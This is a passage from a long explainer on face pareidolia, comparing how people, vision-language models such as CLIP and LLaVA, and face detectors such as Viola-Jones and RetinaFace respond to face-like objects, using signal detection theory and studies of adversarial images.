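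The controls are also needed to interpret low rates. YOLOv8, a detector for everyday objects, reported a person in 8.6 percent of the labelled regions. On the 400 pictures with controls, it did so about as often in the backgrounds (6.5 percent) as in the labelled regions (6.25 percent), so the 8.6 percent rate alone is not good evidence of mild pareidolia. Some of the backgrounds may contain real people.

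### Why CLIP prefers the shuffled pictures

Both versions of CLIP labeled shuffled regions "Human" much more often than intact ones. The smaller version gave this label to 86 percent of shuffled objects, compared with 71 percent of photographs of real faces. Shuffling destroys the arrangement that people rely on to see a face in an object, so one would expect it to have the opposite effect on people.

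The edges of the tiles might have caused this, so Chen and colleagues also removed the arrangement without using tiles, by strongly blurring the regions or scrambling them mathematically. CLIP classified between 84 and 98 percent of these pictures as Human. However, drawing a grid of lines over the intact regions also raised the smaller version's rate from 19 to 72 percent. So tile edges can have a large effect, but the reversal also occurs without them.

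The lack of a threshold helps explain these results. A shuffled picture only has to match "a human face" slightly better than the other descriptions, and "none of the above" doesn't describe anything a picture could resemble. Chen and colleagues suggest that small face-like fragments may also favour the human description, perhaps because CLIP relies on local texture.

### How wording changes the result

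Chen and colleagues then kept the pictures and models the same and changed only the descriptions. In the shortest version, the generative models saw just the five category names. The longest version added that the crop "may contain a face-like pattern" and widened the human category to include human-like face patterns. These are the percentages that LLaVA-1.5 called Human:

| Wording | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour |
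|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 11% | 17% | 6% | 12% |
| Each category described as a kind of face | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Face-like pattern suggested | 96% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

LLaVA-1.5's apparent response to face-like arrangements depended on the wording. The middle wording by itself would suggest that the model responds to them. With the names alone, it preferred the face-like regions only to the shuffled ones, by 5 points. With the longest wording, it labeled almost everything Human.

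The wider category justifies some of the increase for the face-like regions, since many of them contain a human-like face pattern, but it can't justify the same answer for a plain patch of colour.

CLIP changed in the other direction when Chen and colleagues gave it four texts for each category. The new texts for "other" described things a picture could match, such as household objects without a face. The smaller CLIP's Human rate rose from 19 to 36 percent for face-like regions and fell from 86 to 22 percent for shuffled ones, so its selectivity against shuffling rose from −67 to +14 points. Across all 4,536 pictures, the share of shuffled regions it classified as "other" rose from 0.5 to 62 percent.

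The better description of "other" may not explain all of the new selectivity, because the texts for "human" changed too, and one of them mentioned two eyes and a mouth. But the description of "other" matters a lot, since CLIP labeled 86 percent of the plain patches as Human when that text was just "not a face". The selectivity was also incomplete. With four texts per category, the larger CLIP still labeled 58 percent of the regions scrambled without tile edges as Human, compared with 36 percent of the intact ones.

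Wording has much less influence when a picture is clear. All three generative models called at least 93 percent of real faces Human under every wording. Takatsuki and colleagues found a similar limit with the duck-rabbit, a drawing that can be seen as either animal. Hints such as "It's Easter" changed which animal LLaVA-1.5 reported, but had almost no effect on pictures that clearly showed only the other animal. LLaVA-1.5's answers for plain patches show that this limit may not hold when nothing in the picture contradicts the hint.

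### Does a model have a fixed set of face cues?

Viola-Jones detects faces using a fixed set of brightness comparisons selected during training. The cues that CLIP uses for faces can't be fully specified without naming the text descriptions it is given. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes the text half of CLIP as producing the weights of a classifier, so each new set of descriptions creates a new classifier for the same visual information.

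Changing the descriptions doesn't change the visual information, because CLIP processes the picture separately from the text. If the image encoder doesn't record a property, no wording can make it a cue. The descriptions determine which of the recorded properties count towards "Human" and how much. Takatsuki and colleagues found something comparable inside LLaVA, where a duck-rabbit picture produced competing signals for the two animals. Verbal hints and changes to the picture influenced the model's answer by different routes.

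A picture that passes as a person under one set of descriptions may therefore fail under another, which matters both to an attacker and to a researcher comparing a model's cues with people's. People's reports also depend on what someone has suggested to them, as the experiment with animals in clouds showed. Chen and colleagues did not show their controls or their three wordings to people, so nobody knows how much less people's answers would have changed.

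Chen and colleagues propose that several of these models treat a face as human by default, because most faces in captioned pictures belong to people. CLIP's text encoder offers some support, since in the larger version "a face" has a similarity of 0.915 to "a human face" and 0.869 to "an animal face". Chen and colleagues also point out that ViT, which was trained without text, rarely answered "Human". But ViT compared each region with examples that the annotator had already sorted, and most of those were not in the human category, so its low rate may come from the examples rather than from the lack of text.

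### Limits and newer models

The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and anyone can download them. The largest, LLaVA-1.5, has about 7 billion weights. SmolVLM and Qwen2-VL each have about 2 billion but behaved in opposite ways, so size alone doesn't predict the result.

The forced choice also makes a Human answer ambiguous. The annotator classed about a quarter of the faces as human-looking without believing that anyone was there, and a model's Human answer may likewise indicate only that an object resembled a human face. Qwen2-VL's descriptions of people in plain patches are clearer errors. A better test would have separate questions about whether anything in the picture looks like a face and whether a person is present.

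Cropping tightly around each face removes most of the surroundings that could identify the object. A model that labels a cropped pair of knobs "Human" might label them differently if the image included the rest of the cupboard.

Nobody seems to have published a large controlled test of the leading models of 2026 on illusory, hidden or ambiguous faces. The closest is *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models available by November 2025 on questions about visual illusions. Its category of general illusions includes questions about how many faces a picture contains and whether people are visible. Gemini 3 Pro answered 61 to 68 percent of the questions in that category correctly, depending on the scoring method, while people answered 91 percent correctly. The category also includes questions about rolling balls and leaning towers, and the paper gives no separate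 score for faces.

Tests of hidden content suggest that picture size matters as well. *SemVink* (2025) reports that vision-language models failed to find content hidden in optical illusions, even when instructed to zoom in or out. Shrinking the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels raised the models' accuracy to at least 91 percent.

Larger models can also describe things without any visual evidence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about pictures without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time. This resembles Qwen2-VL's answers without an image, but the questions weren't about faces, and a model that makes up details of a missing picture might still describe a plain grey patch correctly.

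## Different cues or a different threshold, and where the difference comes from

Qwen2-VL described people in plain patches of colour, while RetinaFace detected almost none of the faces that people see in objects. Two observers can disagree this widely even if they rely on the same cues, because one may need much more evidence than the other before reporting a face. Psychologists use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made from uncertain evidence, to distinguish a difference in cues from a difference in threshold.

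### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory assumes that every image gives the observer a randomly varying amount of evidence for a face. Faces give more evidence on average than other things do, but the amounts overlap, so no threshold for reporting a face avoids every mistake. A report of a face is a hit if a face is present and a false alarm if not.

*Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives the two standard measures:

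sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50 percent, 1.28 for 90 percent and 2.33 for 99 percent, and the same numbers with a minus sign for 10 and 1 percent. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from faces and the average from everything else. A positive bias means that the observer leans towards reporting no face. These observers are invented:

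| Observer | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to report a face | 99% | 10% | 2.33 + 1.28 ≈ 3.6 | −0.52 |
| Slow to report a face | 90% | 1% | 1.28 + 2.33 ≈ 3.6 | +0.52 |
| Less able to tell faces apart from other things | 90% | 10% | 1.28 + 1.28 ≈ 2.6 | 0 |

The quick and slow observers have the same sensitivity and opposite biases. If the slow one lowered its threshold far enough, it would have the same rates as the quick one. The observer with a sensitivity of 2.6 can't match either of them at any threshold.

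Two observers can be equally sensitive while using different cues. One might go by dark eyes and the other by skin colour, and both could score 3.6 while missing different faces. According to *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination*, the bias figure can shift because the senses have registered the image differently, as well as because the observer has become more or less willing to say yes. To find out whether two observers share their cues, researchers have to compare which images each one accepts.

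### Why a threshold alone can't explain the mismatch

Suppose that people and a detector did use the same cues and differed only in their thresholds. The argument against this runs as follows:

1. Each observer scores an image by how strongly its cues indicate a face, and reports a face if the score is above the threshold.
2. If both score the same cues in the same way, they rank all images in the same order.
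3. The observer with the lower threshold then accepts every image that the other accepts, and perhaps some more. One set of accepted images lies inside the other.
4. There could therefore be human-only faces or machine-only faces, but not both.
5. For at least one detector, both exist.
6. So a difference in threshold can't be the whole explanation.

McCoyd and Wagner's work on Viola-Jones supports the fifth step. The detector rejected evenly blended pictures in which they could still see a face, and it accepted the granite picture in which they could not. Here are invented scores for three such images:

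| Image | Score | People | Viola-Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a face | 9 | Face | Face |
| Face showing faintly through granite | 5 | Face | No face |
| Granite picture made by the search program | 2 | No face | Face |

People's answers fit any threshold between 2 and 5. No threshold fits the detector's answers, because one low enough to accept the granite picture, which scores 2, would also accept the faint face, which scores 5 and which the detector rejected. Changing the scores can't make both sets of answers fit, because if the granite picture scored higher than the faint face, a threshold could fit the detector's answers but not people's.

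The comparison is fair only if people and the computer vision system receive the same image. This excludes goggles that dazzle a camera with infrared light, which people can't see. People also have to answer the same question throughout. An electrical outlet counts as a face that only people detect if they are asked whether something looks like a face, but not if they are asked whether a person is there. A man in heavy face paint counts as one under either question, so the argument doesn't depend on outlets.

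There is less evidence of machine-only faces for RetinaFace, at least when nobody has tampered with its training. But average precision provides another test because it covers every threshold. If RetinaFace scored face-like objects above ordinary background and merely had a high threshold, its average precision on them would be high. Hamilton and colleagues measured less than 8 percent, so lowering the threshold would have added many wrong boxes along with the faces. A threshold could still account for part of the shortfall if the evaluation program discarded boxes with very low confidence before the calculation.

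Two observers can score images differently because one uses a cue the other lacks, or because both use dark eyes and the outline of the head but weight them differently. The argument doesn't show which explanation is correct, and it doesn't rule out a difference in thresholds as well.

### Could random error produce the same pattern?

People don't always give the same answer to the same picture. Two observers who use the same cues and the same threshold might each accept a borderline picture as a face half of the time. If their errors are independent, the first will accept it and the second reject it on 25 percent of occasions, and the reverse will happen on another 25 percent. So observers can disagree in both directions without using different cues.

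Random error matters most for borderline pictures, where the judgment changes from one occasion to the next. Some known disagreements between people and detectors are much more stable. Facebook's detector missed 98 of 100 faces with a white bar over the eyes, though few people would overlook any of them. Viola-Jones detected a face in nearly all webcam images of the best of McCoyd and Wagner's pictures with a white cover, though it is less certain how people would judge that picture.

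A better check is to compare how often people agree with the machine and how often they agree with each other. Random error would reduce both. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, made this comparison for objects. They chose 20 images that didn't look like any familiar object but that ten neural networks confidently classified as one. A hundred people picked a label for each image from four options, including the networks' label. Two networks chosen at random agreed more than 90 percent of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10 percent of the time. People agreed with each other more often than with the networks.

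This is hard to explain by carelessness or chance. But Dujmović and colleagues had picked the other three labels because they shared visible features with the image, such as its colour, and those features drew people towards the same wrong answers. When they used random labels instead, people chose the networks' label more often than expected by chance.

Nobody seems to have run this check on human-only and machine-only faces. The agreement among Villani and Maiello's observers could provide a baseline. If a detector's scores matched a person's ratings as well as those observers' ratings matched each other, there would be little reason to think the detector used different cues than the person did for those pictures.

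### Pictures that only a search can find

The granite picture raises a different doubt, because the search program could have combined many tiny peculiarities of the detector into a picture that no camera would record by accident. One such picture is enough to show that the two sets are not nested, but it is very weak evidence of how often people and the detector disagree in ordinary life.

People may have similar weaknesses that nobody has found. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes mistakes on noisy or naturally varied images. People do make such mistakes, but any adversarial examples would be hard to find because researchers can't put a person through thousands of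 rounds of a search. Even if Ford and colleagues are right, people and networks may be vulnerable to different images.

Answering this doubt requires pictures that nobody designed. For *Faces in Places*, 't Hart, Abresch and Einhäuser collected some by running Viola-Jones on videos from cameras that people had worn while exploring their surroundings. The detector reported many faces where there were none. They state that nobody who looked for longer would mistake any of these patterns for a real face. The detector also missed some real faces, often because they were small, shadowed, partly covered or turned away.

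Both kinds of disagreement therefore occur in ordinary video, but false alarms are much more common than misses. 't Hart and colleagues describe the detector's standard settings as "rather liberal" and found too few obvious misses to use in an experiment. A low threshold would produce this imbalance, so a difference in threshold may explain many of Viola-Jones's disagreements with people, though it can't explain all of them.

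### How the detector's mistakes look to people

The best argument that people and detectors share cues is that a detector's mistakes can also mislead people. 't Hart and colleagues tested this with 50 real faces that Viola-Jones had found in the videos, 50 of its false alarms, and 50 regions of matching size and position where it had correctly reported no face. Eight people each completed 1,500 trials. In each trial, they saw two of these pictures side by side for 0.02 seconds, followed by a meaningless pattern that kept them from seeing any more, and then had to look as quickly as possible towards the side where the face had been. Another eight people pressed a button instead.

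| Pair of pictures | Choice counted | By eye movement | By button |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm and non-face | False alarm | 55.5% | 51.8% |
| Real face and false alarm | Real face | 72.9% | 80.2% |
| Real face and non-face | Real face | 77.4% | 82.5% |

This design suits the question because it removes the threshold. Everyone has to choose one of the two pictures, so it makes no difference how readily a person reports a face. With two options, signal detection theory converts the share of choices into a distance between the two kinds of picture:

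distance = √2 × z(share of choices)

For the eye movements, this gives 1.06 between real faces and non-faces, 0.86 between real faces and false alarms, and 0.20 between false alarms and non-faces. The two shorter distances add up to the longest, as they would if all three kinds of picture lay on a single scale. For people, then, the false alarms, which the detector had classified as faces, lay about a fifth of the way from non-faces to real faces.

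So the patterns that Viola-Jones accepts contain some evidence that people use, but people also need cues that these patterns mostly lack. One is colour, which Viola-Jones doesn't use. In a further experiment with eight new people, colour made it easier to pick the real face over a false alarm. Turning a false alarm on its side made people less likely to choose it, which suggests that the arrangement of light and dark had misled them. Overall brightness and contrast don't explain the effect, since the false alarms and the non-faces were similar in both.

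't Hart and colleagues conclude that the resemblance between people and the detector is limited to very early, automatic vision, because it disappeared when people responded by pressing a button instead of moving their eyes. The evidence for this limit is weak. Results for the eight people in the button group ranged from 43.4 to 64.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 57 percent. That interval includes the 55.5 percent found for eye movements, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of the same size with buttons.

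The researchers also tested the Viola-Jones detector on faces reduced to pure black and white areas, which people detect well. It found 28 of 50. When the researchers based the cutoff between black and white on the brightness of the face rather than of the whole picture, it found 44. Many of the faces it missed were also hard for people to make out, so some of its misses, like some of its false alarms, resemble human ones.

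### Images designed to fool networks

In experiments with objects, Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that researchers had computed to fool a network and asked them to guess the network's label. In one experiment, with two labels to choose from, people picked the network's label 74 percent of the time. In another, with 48 labels, 88 percent of people did better than chance.

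Dujmović and colleagues show that the 88 percent figure mostly reflects how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement. A person who matched the network on as few as 2 of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it once. By this method, 45 percent of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the network. On average, people chose the network's label for 10 percent of the images, compared with 2 percent expected by chance, and they did no better than chance on 21 of the 48 images.

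A few images looked like the object the network named, such as a chain-link fence. For many others, people seem to have used a general feature to rule out labels. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the images and four labels each. People chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5 percent of the time when all four labels fitted the image's obvious features, hardly above the 25 percent expected by chance. The researchers also made new images that looked like television static, and people's choices for those were at chance. People and networks can therefore share a coarse cue, such as an orange curve, without sharing whatever makes a network confident that the image shows a volcano.

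Other researchers slightly altered ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that alterations which fool many different networks also influence people who see the picture only briefly. The later study by Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. In one of its experiments, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, such as an omelette, with one altered to make networks classify it as, for example, a cat and the other as a truck. In some blocks of trials people were asked to choose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Because their choices between the same two copies depended on the question, they can't just have been choosing the clearer copy.

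When no pixel value was changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people's choices between the altered copies matched the networks' 52 percent of the time. The choices of a network that had played no part in making the alterations matched 85.3 percent of the time. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) adds that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The effect on people is real but tiny, so the alterations must contain something that people register but networks weight far more heavily. This fits a difference in weights better than a complete difference in cues.

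None of these experiments measured face detection. Veerabadran and colleagues describe the closest one, in which Yuan and colleagues trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in macaques. They then used the network to alter pictures towards a chosen category, for example so that a human face would be categorized as a monkey's. People and monkeys both responded as the network predicted, but the changes were easy to see, so people could have guessed which answer the researchers expected.

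### The training task

If people and detectors weigh cues differently, it may be because they learned different tasks. A face detector learns only to locate faces, while people also learn to recognize individuals and name thousands of objects.

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, tested whether the task a network is trained on affects how it responds to face-like objects. They trained one network design in five ways, using pictures of 1,714 people and 423 categories of object. Some networks learned to identify each person, while others learned only to put all faces into one category. Similarly, some learned to tell the object categories apart, while others learned only to put all objects into one category. None of the networks was trained on face-like objects.

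Gupta and Dobs then compared the networks with Wardle and colleagues' brain recordings, using the same 96 pictures, which form 4,560 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how differently a network responded to the two pictures, and how differently the brain responded at each moment. They correlated the two lists of differences. A high correlation means that pictures that produce similar responses in a network also produce similar responses in the brain.

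In another test, they gave each network a new final stage that chose between "face" and "object". They then covered parts of the face-like objects to see which parts supported the answer "face".

| Training task | Highest correlation with the brain recordings | Share of the "eye" area that supported "face" |
|---|---|---|
| Identify people and name objects | 0.13 | 72% |
| Name objects only | 0.14 | 42% |
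| Name objects, with all faces as one category | 0.13 | 52% |
| Identify people only | 0.08 | 46% |
| Identify people, with all objects as one category | 0.07 | 48% |

The three networks that learned to name objects matched the brain better than the two that did not. Learning to identify people as well did not improve the match, although Gupta and Dobs had expected it to. But only the network that learned both tasks relied on an object's "eyes" to classify it as a face, as previous research suggests people do.

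That network also came closest to the brain in how its responses developed. In the recordings, responses to face-like objects strongly resembled responses to ordinary objects and more weakly resembled responses to human faces. The network trained on both tasks showed the same pattern from its fifth layer onwards. The network trained only to name objects represented the face-like ones mainly as faces until its last few layers, while the network trained only to identify people hardly represented them as faces at all.

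The correlations are low, partly because they cover everything that distinguishes the 96 pictures, including differences between human faces. Gupta and Dobs found that treating face-like objects as faces accounted for at most about 0.2 percent of the variation. The resemblance between face-like objects and faces also shrank when they evened out simple properties of the pictures, such as brightness. Only 32 of the pictures showed face-like objects, and all five networks had the same design. The result for the eyes is more striking, but it depends on a measure that counts every pixel with a positive effect, however small.

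The experiment also didn't include a network trained only to separate faces from everything else, as detectors such as RetinaFace are. The closest of its five networks put all faces into a single category, and it treated face-like objects much as it treated faces in every layer but the last. So learning to detect faces doesn't by itself prevent a network from responding to face-like objects. But that network also had to name 423 kinds of object, whereas RetinaFace treats every object as background.

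Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to face detection in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*. They took five networks trained to name objects and retrained only the final layer of each to choose between "face" and "object", using faces from WIDER FACE. Depending on the network, the retrained versions classified only 13 to 20 percent of 300 face-like objects as faces, though this was more than the 5 to 7 percent of ordinary objects. The ordinary objects came from a different picture collection, so some of this gap may reflect the type of photograph.

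Together, these experiments make it likely that learning about objects makes a network more prone to treat face-like objects as faces. As of 2026, however, nobody seems to have trained a detector such as RetinaFace to name objects as well, and then measured whether its responses to face-like objects became more like people's.

### The training images

The evidence for the effect of training images is more direct, because researchers have changed the images and seen the same detector produce different results. RetinaFace detected more face-like objects after fine-tuning on animal faces, and a detector for newborn babies improved after fine-tuning on images of other babies. Stein and colleagues suggest that people's experience may matter in a similar way.

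Pictures of objects seem to be enough to produce some pareidolia without animal faces, though animal faces may add to it. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiment with networks whose original training had included no animal pictures, and these networks were also more likely to classify face-like objects than ordinary ones as faces. Human faces are harder to rule out as a source. Zhao and colleagues describe the faces in ImageNet, which they used for their first experiment, as blurred, but Gupta and Dobs note that many of ImageNet's object pictures contain faces.

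A more basic difficulty is that the labels change along with the images. When Hamilton and colleagues trained RetinaFace on face-like objects, they also labeled those objects, such as outlets, as faces. The network may have learned new cues, or it may have learned to accept objects whose cues it already recorded. Retraining only the final layers on face-like objects would help distinguish these possibilities. If that raised average precision as much as retraining the whole network did, the network must have already recorded the cues, and the original labels had trained it to ignore them.

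Larger training sets may bring networks closer to people in general. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which networks trained on more images resisted adversarial alterations better, and they report that the best networks already outperformed people on images with some kinds of noise. The networks' errors still differed systematically from people's. More images of the same kind might not help with outlets, because those would still count as background. RetinaFace had the same blind spot when Chen and colleagues tested it in 2026.

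### Texture and other patterns that people ignore

Texture is the best-known example of a pattern that networks may use and people overlook. Veerabadran and colleagues cite earlier research, including work by Geirhos and colleagues, for the idea that networks rely heavily on texture while people go by shape. Researchers can measure this difference with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a teapot covered in zebra stripes. A network's shape bias is the share of its decisions that follow the shape.

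Veerabadran and colleagues used each of two networks to alter the same photographs towards another object, and asked 396 people which version looked more like that object. The networks were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but had shape biases of 46.9 and 41.7 percent. People more often chose the versions made with the more shape-based network, whose alterations tended to follow the edges in the picture. Relying more on shape may make a network a better guide to human perception, but the two networks also differed in their whole design, so the result may have another cause.

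Ilyas and colleagues proposed a more general explanation, which Dujmović and colleagues summarise. Networks learn some patterns in photographs because they help predict what the picture shows. Adversarial alterations work by reversing these patterns with tiny changes to the pixels. On this view, the network is using genuine evidence that people ignore. Dujmović and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which researchers added to every training picture a single pixel that indicated its category. The networks learned to classify pictures by that pixel alone.

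Zhou and Firestone argue that people may miss such patterns because the alterations are too small for the eye to detect, in which case missing them wouldn't be evidence about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when an object changes colour or appears at an unusual angle, and people can see both changes clearly. The 52 percent result supports neither side completely, since it shows that people register some very small alterations but give them little weight.

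For faces, texture may not be the main difference, since training RetinaFace on outlines helped only slightly with face-like objects. Yang and colleagues' two kinds of patch suggest that face detectors use both face-like arrangements and patterns that people ignore. The shape-bias measurements given here all come from networks that classify everyday objects, so they can't show how much face detectors in use in 2026 rely on shape or on texture.

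### The cost of each kind of error

Missing a face and reporting one that isn't there may have very different costs, and these costs should affect the threshold. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers can adjust their threshold to suit the payoffs for hits and false alarms. How common faces are matters too. If correct answers cost nothing, an observer who wants to keep total costs low should report a face when

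chance of this evidence from a face ÷ chance of it from a non-face > (non-faces ÷ faces) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Viola and Jones's test contained 507 faces in about 75 million windows, or roughly one face for every 148,000 windows. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the detector should report a face only when the evidence is at least 148,000 times as likely in a window with a face as in one without. (The true threshold is a little lower, because several overlapping windows can fit the same face.) If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to about 1,480. In an experiment where half of the pictures contain faces and both errors are equally bad, the threshold would be 1.

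People plausibly have reason to set a low threshold. Seeing a face in tree bark wastes only a glance, while overlooking a person or a predator could be much more harmful. 't Hart and colleagues describe earlier research in which people exploring their surroundings turned their heads towards patterns that Viola-Jones had mistaken for faces, but often did not then look directly at them. A first response that takes little effort may therefore need less evidence than a closer look. This finding is consistent with the explanation above, but it doesn't measure the consequences of either error.

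If the penalties for errors affect only the threshold, they can't produce both human-only and machine-only faces, because a looser threshold accepts every face that a stricter one does. During training, however, a heavier penalty for false alarms could teach a network to rely on cues that electrical outlets lack, such as skin colour. Moving the confidence threshold after training doesn't change the cues the network uses.

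To measure how much of the mismatch comes from the threshold, researchers could pay people for each hit and fine them for each false alarm, varying the amounts to shift their threshold. They would then run a detector on the same pictures at every confidence threshold and find the settings at which people and the detector agree best. Any stable disagreements that remained would have to come from the cues or their weights. No published experiment seems to have done this for faces.
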